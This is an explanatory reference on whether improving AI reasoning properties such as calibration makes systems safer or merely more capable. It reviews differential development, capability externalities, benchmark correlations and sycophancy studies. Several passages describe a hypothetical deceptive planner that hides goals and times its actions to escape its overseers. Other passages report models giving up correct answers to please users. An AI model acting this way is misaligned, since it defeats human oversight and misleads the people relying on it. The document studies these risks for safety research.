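# How to judge whether a reasoning property makes AI safer or merely more capable

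## The question and where it comes from

A reasoning property is a quality of how an AI system forms, revises or expresses its conclusions, as distinct from its knowledge or goals. Researchers promote several such properties as good for AI safety, but these properties can also raise general capability, the ability that underlies a model's scores on most ordinary tasks. A more capable system can do more damage if its goals are bad.

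Suppose that a language model is right only about 70% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure, and that a developer trains it until such claims are right about 90% of the time. When a doctor asks about a drug interaction, the model now states that it is only 60% sure instead of answering confidently, so she looks it up. But suppose the model is also a deceptive planner, meaning an AI that pursues hidden goals and plans around its overseers, the people or trusted systems that check its work and can correct or stop it. Such a model has to guess whether an overseer will notice an altered file, or whether a tempting opportunity is a trap. Its overconfidence was an accidental safeguard, because it would sometimes have led the model to act too early and give itself away. The training that helps the doctor also removes this safeguard, because the model can now better judge when to wait.

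Almost any gain in ability makes a model somewhat safer, because a better model makes fewer mistakes. It is therefore not enough to say that an improvement of this kind "helps safety". The harder question is whether it has a differential benefit, meaning a safety gain beyond what the accompanying rise in general capability would have brought. This idea predates language models and comes from arguments about nanotechnology and biological weapons.

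### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) was pessimistic about bans because somebody will probably build any technology with large commercial potential. For some technologies, a single breach of the ban could kill everyone. His example was destructive nanobots that copy themselves in the natural environment. He argued that governments and funders can instead influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. His policy of "differential technological development" is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

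Bostrom added that developments that advance offence and defence equally are neutral for security, unless a country that "we identify as responsible" makes them, in which case they add to its lead over potential enemies.

Bostrom also counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early. He argued that it would bring its own dangers, but humanity would have to face those eventually, and in the meantime a superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the gap between the first dangerous nanotechnology and an adequate defence. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, found this "not obvious at all", since a superintelligence that helped attackers more than defenders would make matters worse. Nielsen suspected that few people today would still consider superintelligence protective, and wondered how much such judgments simply reflect current worries,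 since in 2002 many people were publicly anxious about nanotechnology and fewer about AI. People who want to improve AI reasoning for safety's sake still make the same kind of argument as Bostrom, that a general ability, dangerous in itself, is worth having early because it helps against other dangers.

Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett, Dafoe and Sandberg turned Bostrom's few paragraphs into a fuller policy proposal. Their model case was climate change, where governments pushed low-emission technologies ahead of the alternatives. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, proposed doing the same across a whole portfolio of technologies, and they sorted the members of the portfolio by how they interact with a risk. Some technologies increase it. Against these stand three kinds of helper, which Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter based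 partly on the joint paper, explained with examples:

- A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself. Carbon capture does this to a fossil-fuel power plant, and the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s do it to a bomb.
- A defensive technology lowers the risk and leaves the risky technology as it is. Sandberg's example is the seat belt, which protects the passenger without changing the basic technology of the car.
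- A substitute delivers the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does in place of coal.

The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives relative to other technologies. Sandbrink and his co-authors concluded that both are sometimes possible. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the version published in a journal, kept both conditions under the new name.

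Foresight is the weaker of the two. Sandberg recalled that Soviet military censors in the 1960s saw no reason to hold back Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar. American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber. Nielsen collected cases where well-informed people disagree even when they can see what the technology is. Many analysts thought Reagan's "Star Wars" missile shield, though apparently defensive, would make an American first strike more likely by leaving the United States less exposed to retaliation. A brain-computer interface might help people keep up with AI or let a government or company dominate its users. In Nielsen's experience, people on each side of such disputes call their own answer obvious. He recommended caution with all such technologies and regular re-evaluation by independent judges.

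Sandberg concludes that the approach works best where a protective technology acts directly on the problem, and less well with general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and often mixed. Reasoning is highly general-purpose, so this limitation applies to it.

### When both technologies sit in one system

The scheme doesn't work for a reasoning property inside a single AI system, because it assumes that the helpful thing and the harmful thing are separate. A vaccine and a biological weapon draw on some of the same biology, but different laboratories develop them with different budgets, so a government can fund one and forbid the other. In the opening example, the model warns the doctor using the same judgement it would use to estimate its chance of being caught. One training run produces both abilities at the same time, so nobody can delay the dangerous one without also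 delaying the useful one.

Bostrom's exception for responsible countries does not carry over easily to AI either. A state usually knows which army is its own, but a developer who wants to improve reasoning only in models with good goals cannot yet establish which models have them.

Researchers can still adjust the balance between the two effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, explained this with three imaginary models. A researcher starts from model A and wants to raise its score on some safety measure. Models B and C both score higher than A on that measure, but B is otherwise no more capable than A, while C is more capable all round. They called the extra capability in C a capability externality, a side effect of work meant to improve safety. They argued that nobody can tell from the safety score alone whether C is worse than A, because greater intelligence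 can help or harm safety. They asked safety researchers to measure both effects and to improve safety by more than it would have improved by default.

Their examples show how thoroughly safety and capability are entangled. Pretraining makes models more accurate and more robust. A better model of the world makes an agent more capable and less likely to cause unintended harm. Work meant to improve safety can also improve capabilities. A developer who trains a model on user preferences in the name of human values may mostly end up with a smarter model, since users prefer smarter models. The example closest to this report's subject is in the review questions for the textbook unit *Safety and General Capabilities*. More capable language models are better at avoiding harmful answers, but their added reasoning capacity might also make them better at deceiving people.

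A year after Hendrycks and Mazeika, *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) reached a similar view from a funder's perspective. Alignment work (technical work to make AI systems act as their developers intend) reduces the risk of accidents and misuse, but it also makes products more useful, often through the same technique. Companies already have a strong incentive to pay for usefulness. The paper therefore argued that governments and foundations should first support the work with the highest ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness, partly because funding other work might merely replace what a company would have done anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested that the most cautious researchers avoid capability externalities altogether. *Safeguarding the safeguards* was less strict, because it held that a funder with a lot of money will use up the best opportunities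 and may reasonably move on to work with a lower ratio.

Guest and colleagues also proposed that researchers share some "dual-use" findings, which could advance capabilities as well as safety, only with groups working to reduce risk. This would separate the benefits from the dangers a little, because a developer who cannot keep the dangerous side of a reasoning property out of a model can still keep the training method from careless competitors. It would not reduce the risk that the careful developer's own model turns out to be deceptive.

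### Abilities, propensities and reasoning properties

Much of the disagreement about whether better reasoning is safer comes from confusing three things. An ability is what a model can do when it tries. A propensity is what the model tends to do. For example, many models can write a convincing fraudulent email but tend to refuse. A reasoning property describes how the model reaches and expresses its conclusions, whatever they are about and whatever the model then does with them.

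Hendrycks and Mazeika separated safety from capability using an old philosophical distinction between moral and intellectual virtues. An agent can be knowledgeable, inquisitive, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest, just or kind. Its skill at weighing evidence does not determine what it wants to achieve with that skill. If that is right, improving a purely intellectual virtue cannot make a badly motivated system well motivated, and the case for its safety benefit has to rest on something else, such as fewer honest mistakes or easier checking by overseers.

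Yet the distinction between moral and intellectual virtues is harder to apply than it looks, as Hendrycks and Mazeika's own advice on truthfulness shows. They split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. They argued that accuracy plainly belongs to general capability, so researchers who want a clear safety gain should work on calibration and honesty. Honesty is a moral virtue and a propensity, but calibration looks like an intellectual virtue, and the model in the opening example shows how a dishonest system could use it. Hendrycks and Mazeika may still be right to favour calibration, but the distinction alone is not enough to justify that choice. Justifying it also requires evidence about how calibration relates to capability in actual models.

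The question is hard partly because several reasoning properties combine an ability with a propensity. To tell a user "I am 60% sure", a model needs to form a sound internal estimate (an ability) and report it faithfully (a propensity). A model planning to deceive its overseers might have a sound estimate but give them a different number. A test that measures only stated confidence cannot by itself show whether the ability or the propensity has improved.

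Five properties come up most often in the debate.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence, stated or internal, and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model makes forecasts with 80% confidence, about 80% of them come true.

Abstention means declining to answer or act when confidence is too low, or when the question has no answer. For example, a model that abstains well answers "I don't know" when asked who won an election that never took place.

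A system is consistent if its judgements agree with one another, which includes following the rules of probability. A model that puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of a dry day at 50% is inconsistent, and we can tell this without knowing whether it will rain.

Legibility is how easily an overseer can follow and check a system's written reasoning. Of the five properties, it is the most directly connected to oversight, because it benefits the reader.

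Conceptual reasoning is reasoning about questions whose answers can't be checked against an available ground truth, as in philosophy or long-range strategy. Unlike the other properties, it is closer to a field of competence than to a single quality, so it is hard to separate from general capability.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

For a long time, researchers could treat this as a matter of etiquette, by reporting side effects and preferring projects that had few. By 2026, some people concerned with safety were deliberately trying to improve AI reasoning. WX Blog's *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities*, written in May 2026 or later, reports that a team under Caspar Oesterheld at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research was working on conceptual reasoning, and that William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought were calling for better strategic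 reasoning. The post also mentions that an OpenAI model had just disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, so AI reasoning was already advancing without safety researchers' involvement.

These plans met what the post calls "strong pushback about dual-use". WX Blog is not hostile to the plans and also favors better reasoning, but it finds no explanation of why better reasoning would help safety more than capabilities. It proposes measuring the desirable qualities against undesirable ones such as strategic deception. This is one blogger's account and names no critics, so it is poor evidence of how large the dispute was.

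The objection had been in print since 2022, when Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the case for advancing reasoning, truth-finding and contemplation in order to study long-term safety problems. They thought such work did not seem robustly beneficial. It also did not seem necessary to them, because researchers could already study plenty of neglected safety problems. In their view, improving general capabilities was obviously not neglected, so safety researchers could let the rest of the field do it and use the results later.

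That reply is strong for any kind of reasoning that companies will improve anyway. It is weaker for a kind that the market leaves behind, and whether calibration, say, or conceptual reasoning falls into that class is an empirical matter that neither side can settle from the armchair. Nor does neglect settle it alone, since a neglected property may still be of more use to a deceptive planner than to its overseers. Five tests bear on the question:

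- Compare the safety gain with the capability trend, and credit the property only with what exceeds the gain that equally capable models would have shown anyway.
- Rank many models by the property and by general capability, and see how closely the two orders agree.
- Train a model to improve the property, and measure what else changes, deception included.
- Work out how much a deceptive planner would gain from the property, compared with an honest model and with the overseers.
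- Estimate whether the improvement brings dangerous systems closer in time, and whether it leaves overseers better able to check them when they come.

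## Measuring a safety gain against the capability trend

Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted every safety project to measure both safety and general capability, and ordinary test results can serve for both. The safety metric might be how well a model resists inputs designed to fool it. For general capability, they suggested correlates such as reward in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With both numbers, a researcher can tell whether a method improved what they called the safety-capabilities balance.

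Besides the imaginary models A, B and C, Hendrycks and Mazeika gave a real example, anomaly detection, which means noticing that an input is unlike the training data. A system that does this can pass the input to a human instead of acting on a bad guess. They plotted the detection performance of ImageNet classifiers against their accuracy, and for ordinary models the two rose together. One method from capabilities research improved both but landed on the trend line, so its model was no safer than expected for its accuracy. The plot also showed that detection can improve without much change in accuracy.

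Higher classification accuracy can improve anomaly detection only so far. The usual measure of detection is the probability that a detector rates a random anomaly as stranger than a random ordinary image, so guessing scores 50%. If the ImageNet trend continued up to a perfect classifier, detection would still reach only about 88%. To get further, researchers have to improve detection at a given level of classification accuracy.

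### A formula for the gain

A short formula, which is this reference's own and not Hendrycks and Mazeika's, expresses the comparison:

D = ΔS − β·ΔC

Here ΔS is the change in the safety score and ΔC the change in the capability score. The slope β is the number of safety points that usually come with one extra capability point among ordinary models. D is the differential benefit, in safety points.

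Suppose β is 0.5. One developer trains a model on much more text, which raises S by 10 and C by 20. On the trend, a capability gain of 20 comes with a safety gain of 0.5 × 20 = 10, so D = 0. Another developer trains a model to state its confidence more accurately, which raises S by 6 and leaves C unchanged, so D = 6. This safety gain is smaller than the first, but all of it is in excess of the trend.

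Researchers in image recognition were already making nearly the same calculation. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings to find which are robust, meaning that they stay accurate on photographs that differ from the standard test set. One classifier's accuracy might drop from 80% to 75% on new photographs, while another's drops from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the new photographs but loses far more, so ranking the two by that score would confuse robustness with ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues fitted a line through standard models and defined "effective robustness" as a model's accuracy on the new photographs minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its accuracy on the standard test set.

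On ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the original test set, the trend line fitted 78 standard models almost perfectly. Most techniques meant to add robustness left models on or near the line. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data. Several trained on a billion Instagram images beat the trend by only about 1.5 percentage points, and one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection fell slightly below it.

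Many claimed safety gains in language models might shrink in the same way, though image classifiers suit this test unusually well because both scores are accuracies on nearly the same task. A language model's calibration and its exam results have less in common, and only tests across many models can establish whether the two are linearly related.

### The choice of baseline

D compares a model with an ordinary model of equal capability. The simplest alternative is to compare the model with itself before the method was applied. This shows whether the model became safer, but it also counts safety gains that came purely from capability. By this standard, the developer who added more text gets credit for all 10 points.

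D has the opposite defect, because it can be positive for a method that makes a model both less safe and less capable. If a method lowers C by 20 and S by 4, then D = −4 + 10 = 6, the same as for the confidence training.

Taori and colleagues found a case of this in classifiers that had been through adversarial training, in which developers train a model on images altered slightly to fool it. On sets of video frames that look alike to a person, these classifiers beat the trend by an average of 6.7 percentage points. But adversarially trained versions of the common network ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without this training. They had lost so much ordinary accuracy that the trend predicted an even worse result. Taori and colleagues concluded that a useful technique should beat both baselines, and the same rule makes sense for reasoning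 properties.

A third baseline is what developers would have built anyway. Suppose confidence training would have become standard a year later because customers want reliable answers. Whoever introduced it early deserves credit for 6 extra points during that year, but not afterward. This comparison matters most to someone deciding which research to fund, but it is also the hardest to make because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. By the same reasoning, a researcher deserves less blame for a capability externality that others would soon have caused.

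### Why the slope and the scores can mislead

Even with the baseline settled, the verdict depends on which test measures ordinary ability. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. The YFCC models looked more robust when ordinary ability was measured by ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was measured by accuracy on YFCC images. Each group did worse on the test that did not match its training, so the trend underestimated how well it would do on shifted data, and the difference looked like robustness.

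Shi and colleagues then predicted robustness from both tests together, and most of the apparent advantage disappeared. In a similar comparison of 148 models on a set of small images called CIFAR-10.2, the average advantage of the ImageNet models fell from 3.9 points to 0.6. The same mistake is possible with language models. If a mathematics exam is used to measure general capability, a model trained mostly on medical text will look weak, and its sound judgement about drug interactions will look like a pure safety gain. With a broader capability score, that judgement would look more ordinary.

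The slope β can also change as models improve. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 did hardly better than chance on it, but among models above that level, performance rose steeply with ordinary accuracy. A researcher who had estimated β only from the weaker models would have put it near zero and mistaken the improvement of every stronger model for a differential benefit. New training methods could similarly change the slope for a reasoning property, so researchers need to re-estimate β for each generation of models.

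Safety and capability also have no common unit. Hendrycks and Mazeika spoke loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but a ratio only makes sense if both scales have a meaningful zero, and no exam score corresponds to zero capability. D avoids the division because β converts capability points into safety points. Still, 6 points on a calibration test are not equivalent to 6 points on an honesty test, and neither number measures how much less likely a disaster has become.

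*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) offers a more meaningful unit, the hazard rate, which is the chance per month that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't already. A constant hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to about an 11% chance over a year. Ideally, researchers would express a safety gain as a reduction in this rate, but nobody has measured how much safety research reduces it.

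A better ratio also doesn't guarantee less danger overall. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of failing badly and would then do 100 units of damage, for an expected harm of 10. Its successor has a 5% chance of failing badly, but because it is more capable and people rely on it more, a failure would do 300 units of damage, which raises the expected harm to 15.

D also omits this danger. It subtracts the safety that normally accompanies a capability gain, but makes no deduction for the extra damage a more capable system could do. A method that adds 14 safety points and 20 capability points has D = 4, and those 4 points may or may not outweigh the added danger.

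This is a good reason for Hendrycks and Mazeika's stricter advice to avoid capability externalities altogether. When C does not change, β drops out of the formula, so the safety gain from the confidence training is 6 points whatever the slope. The unknown harm from extra capability no longer matters either if the capability score covers the dangerous abilities, but it may not. A deceptive planner could get better at judging when overseers are watching and still get the same exam results.

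For work that is hard to measure, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a questionnaire called the X-Risk Sheet. It asks researchers how their work might speed up progress in general capabilities, and whether general cognitive ability strongly predicts the skill being studied in humans. Its list of general goals includes reasoning, planning and prediction, so most projects on conceptual reasoning would have to report that they are likely to advance general capabilities as a side effect. That answer alone would not settle whether a project makes AI safer or merely more capable.

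They filled out a sheet for adversarial training and judged that it improved the balance between safety and capability, since it makes models harder to fool while lowering their ordinary accuracy. But they also marked it as vulnerable to competitive pressure. If a method makes products worse, companies may not use it without regulation, and then even a large D makes no one safer.

### Accepting a capability side effect

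Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, has defended research that fails the strict standard. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he stood by his work between 2017 and 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. RLHF makes models follow their users' wishes better, and so makes them more useful.

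He argued that researchers need to implement basic solutions before they can make much progress on harder alignment problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, use many of the same techniques. Experiments with RLHF also show how it fails, for example when a model learns to mislead the people who rate it.

Christiano expected safety researchers to cause only a small part of total capability progress, because they are few and are not trying to speed it up. He guessed, with heavy caveats, that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also thought it unwise to hold AI back by keeping it bad at doing what people want, because people would then underestimate what the systems could do and progress might come more abruptly.

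In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and thought ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. He estimated that this brought advanced AI forward by roughly 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought it forward by 1 to 4 weeks, and thought that ordinary training on good example dialogues would have produced much the same reaction.

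Comparing the same model with and without RLHF might have helped here. OpenAI had released two models that came close to allowing this, one trained on highly rated outputs and the other with RLHF. But commenters pointed out that the models might also differ in their training data, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of the training method.

Another commenter argued that if somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if nobody else would have, the work was harmful because of its side effects. The reply was that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that harmful side effects have to be weighed against the benefits. That seems right, and it applies to reasoning properties too. Advancing capabilities as a side effect counts against a method, but the safety benefits may still outweigh it.

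Christiano defended work on RLHF, but he did not hold that all progress on it is progress on alignment. He wanted each project to show that it addresses an important failure. His defence gives little support to researchers who improve a model's reasoning in general and only hope that safety will follow.

### Judging research by its character

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that anyone can sort research by its effects. Discoveries often prove useful in unexpected fields. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, could help overseers inspect a model and help developers make it more capable. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how AI is likely to become dangerous. Ngo adds that most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities work, since it improves performance on narrow applications.

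He therefore proposes to define alignment research by two features of the work itself. It focuses on a model's worst behaviour, including rare misbehaviour when the model expects nobody to notice, whereas most research tries to raise average performance. It also aims to understand how a model thinks, while engineering aims to make the model work better. He places work with both features at the alignment end of his spectrum and engineering that raises average performance at the capabilities end.

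By this standard, training a model until its confidence is right on average across thousands of exam questions looks more like capabilities research. Studying how the model represents uncertainty internally, and whether it reports that uncertainty faithfully when it has a reason to lie, looks more like alignment research. Ngo's distinction is useful because D could be the same for both projects, and because researchers can use the distinction to choose projects before there are results to measure. But it can't replace the measurements, because careful research into a model's worst behaviour might still teach developers how to build a more dangerous one.

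### Does safety progress need capability progress?

All these comparisons count only the safety that a model itself gains as it becomes more capable. More capable models might also help people do safety research or give them more realistic systems to study. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in 2026 that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right, D leaves out a benefit of capability progress.

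How capable a model safety researchers need depends on what they are studying. A mathematician doesn't need to run a model to define what it means for a system to exploit a flaw in its reward. But researchers testing whether a monitor catches sabotage need a model capable of sabotage.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. An automated researcher can run thousands of experiments to raise an exam score, but it has no equally clear target for making a model less likely to deceive people.

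Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that safety researchers can leave capability progress to the rest of the field. They also considered the argument that a well-intentioned team should race to build powerful AI before anyone else. They thought it "highly dubious" that a team could reliably keep a large lead. Even if it could, spending the same resources on safety research might reduce risk more.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason to doubt the racing argument. When developers race, researchers have less time to study systems at each level of capability, and competition draws people and computing power away from safety. Racing could therefore reduce the safety progress made at every level, even if better models make each hour of safety research more productive.

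Some people fear that safety research will give companies false confidence and lead them to release models earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied in 2022 that many companies had no credible safety effort, so false confidence was a problem for later. That reply is weaker now that the large developers have built up safety teams and publish safety scores with their models. If a company treats a better calibration score as a reason to release a more capable model sooner, the added risk offsets part of the measured safety gain.

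## Testing across models: does the property rise with general capability?

Measuring a safety gain against the trend requires scores from one model before and after a change. A simpler test compares many existing models. If they rank in nearly the same order on the property as on general capability, a higher score on the property may reflect little more than general capability.

Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, applied this test to dozens of safety benchmarks (standard sets of scored test questions) in *Safetywashing* (2024). They use the title word to mean passing off a capability gain as a safety gain. For example, a company might train a larger model that does better on a "truthfulness" benchmark, then advertise the result as progress on safety. They distrusted verbal arguments about which properties are separate from capability. For most fields of safety research,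 they wrote down plausible arguments on both sides, then measured how benchmark scores related to general capability.

### From benchmark scores to a correlation

The analysis started with a table that had one row for each of 26 openly available chat models and one column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, including logic puzzles, medical exam questions and school mathematics. Since the benchmarks use different scales, each column was standardised so that a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average model.

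They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out the most. This sum is called the first principal component, and it served as the capability score:

Cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢ₁ is the standardised score of model i on the first benchmark, and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The squared weights sum to 1. If the weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. Actual scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

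This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results, so the models differed mostly in how good they were at nearly everything. Among 27 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants, it accounted for 78.3%. It also correlated very closely with the computing power used in training.

Finally, the authors arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capability score. They called the result the capabilities correlation. Spearman's measure compares only the two orders and ignores the size of the gaps. If there are n models without ties, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

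ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose both lists rank five models in the same order, except that the top two are swapped. Then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%. Identical orders give 100% and exactly opposite orders give −100%.

Ren and colleagues judged what counts as a high correlation by looking at tests meant to measure similar things. Scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A safety benchmark with a correlation in that range tracks general capability about as closely as one capability benchmark tracks another. They treated anything below 40% as low, which is a convention rather than a statistical threshold.

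### What the models of 2024 showed

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Picking the truth over a common misconception | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
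| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite prompts written to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that helps with biological weapons | −87.5% |

The two ends of the table roughly match the distinction between abilities and propensities. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what the model does. The paper offers this distinction as a possible explanation but warns against relying on it without measurement.

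A correlation of −87.5% means that dangerous knowledge grows almost in step with capability, which is bad for safety. Resistance to sycophancy correlated with capability at −66.8%, about as strongly as capability tests correlate with one another on average, but in the opposite direction. No company could present a larger model as progress on such a benchmark, which was the authors' main concern, but a negative correlation does not show that the property is separate from capability.

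These results all come from models from 2024 or earlier. Eight of the 26 models were different sizes of Qwen 1.5, and GPT-4o scored clearly above the whole group. The study directly measured only one of the five reasoning properties, calibration, and two common ways of scoring it gave opposite results.

Conceptual reasoning would probably do badly on this test, because reasoning is already part of the capability score. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The benchmarks meant to test reasoning ranked the models so much like those meant to test knowledge that the paper could not treat the two as distinct concepts. A new benchmark for philosophical or strategic reasoning would have to be unusual to avoid this overlap.

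### The argument from what scale will solve

Ren and colleagues conclude from their correlations that safety researchers, who have limited time and money, should work on problems that will remain or get worse as models become more capable. Their argument starts from the "Bitter Lesson", the observation from AI's history that, as computing power gets cheaper, methods that make good use of more of it overtake methods tuned to a fixed amount. Developers will therefore keep training more capable models. If a safety property rises with capability, and the benchmark captures that property, later models will have more of it even if no safety researcher works on it.

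On this view, a high correlation is good news about future models and a reason to work on something else. Proponents of this view even hoped for training techniques that would tie a safety property to capability. Once developers had widely adopted such a technique, the property would improve as models scaled, and researchers could move on.

This partly clarifies the earlier advice from Hendrycks and Mazeika to leave general reasoning to the rest of the field. A high correlation with general capability suggests that companies will improve a reasoning property anyway. But this assumes that a trend among past models will continue in future ones, and such trends have reversed before. Larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated human misconceptions more often. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that still larger models reversed the trend.

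### Sycophancy since 2024

Sycophancy is a good case for checking the trend, because many researchers have since measured it. It also bears on reasoning, because a sycophantic model's conclusions depend on who is asking. In the test behind the −66.8% figure, a user describes his background and opinions and then asks a question with two possible answers. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues, who created the test, had already found that larger models more often repeat the user's preferred answer.

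On questions of fact, by contrast, newer results show less sycophancy in larger models. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 open models about 42,000 questions, each with a single verifiable answer. They asked each question alone, with a correct opinion from the user, and with an incorrect one. Larger models were less likely to drop a right answer for the user's wrong one, but users' opinions swayed every model. When the opinion was wrong, the phrase "we think", which presents it as shared between user and model, cut average accuracy by 29 percentage points. Larger models were also no better at correcting their own mistakes. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports that sycophancy fell even more steeply with size among small models that score fantasy characters from images (correlation −0.96).

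This difference likely arises because a more knowledgeable model is better able to defend a correct factual answer. Matters of opinion have no right answer to defend, and a model that is better at guessing the user's view can more easily agree with it.

The difficulty of the questions also affects the comparison. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 and the far stronger GPT-5.1 received 100 hard mathematics problems with misleading hints. GPT-5.1 followed the hint in 8 cases and GPT-3.5 in none. The paper's explanation is that a model needs some skill to invent a plausible route to a wrong answer. On an easier set, GPT-3.5 gave in 24–32% of the time, so its result on the hard problems was not evidence that it resists misleading hints.

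Sycophancy also persists in more capable models. *BrokenMath* (2025) turned competition problems into plausible but false statements and tested whether models would go along with them. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, still did so in 29.0% of cases. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave in to pressure more often than GPT-4.1 (18.0% versus 13.0%). But GPT-4.1 accepted claims so readily before anyone applied pressure that it had few chances left to give in, so its lower rate may not mean that it is more robust.

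Accuracy and sycophancy can rise together even within a single model. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that a Qwen model was both most accurate and most sycophantic in English, where it scored 73% on the MMLU exam and abandoned 63% of its correct answers under pressure. In Japanese, its least accurate language, it abandoned 25%. This pattern does not hold for every model, since a Llama model often abandoned correct answers in every language and a GPT model rarely did in any.

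These studies use different tests, and most test only a few models, so they don't establish a new trend. But they show that nobody can use the 2024 figure to predict whether the next model will be more sycophantic.

Newer correlations between capability and other propensities are mostly weak or unstable. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's rating for general quality and its tendency to avoid dangerous behaviour. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares exam scores with two kinds of safe behaviour in 21 models from 2024 and 2025. Exam scores correlated at −0.44 with refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and at +0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. In an enlarged group of about 40 models, the correlations were −0.16 and +0.34. Chance could account for both shifts.

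### How the choice of benchmark changes the answer

Different benchmarks for the same property can correlate differently with general capability. The 81.2% correlation for TruthfulQA comes from its multiple-choice version. When Ren and colleagues had the chat models write their own answers and asked GPT-4o to judge whether these were true, the correlation fell to 32.8%, which they class as low. When they also took into account whether the answers were informative, it rose to 72.9%. A weak model can score well on truth alone by avoiding the question, since a reply such as "I have no comment" isn't false. Anyone testing abstention this way has to decide how much credit to give an uninformative answer, and that choice may determine whether abstention appears to rise with capability.

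The other results show similar splits. Scores on ETHICS as a whole had a correlation of 82.2% with general capability, but the correlation for its questions about duties was 38.8%. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation was 76.8% when the passage contained the answer and −37.3% when it did not.

The scoring format also affects how benchmarks rank models. In Desai and colleagues' data, two benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or an AI judge, tended to rank models alike. A shared format predicted this about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. A multiple-choice benchmark for refusals was grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the other refusal tests. Some of TruthfulQA's high correlation may therefore arise because many capability exams are also multiple choice.

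Their results still support part of the 2024 finding. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks, positively or negatively, than with one another. Their findings also held in separate analyses of models from before and after October 2024.

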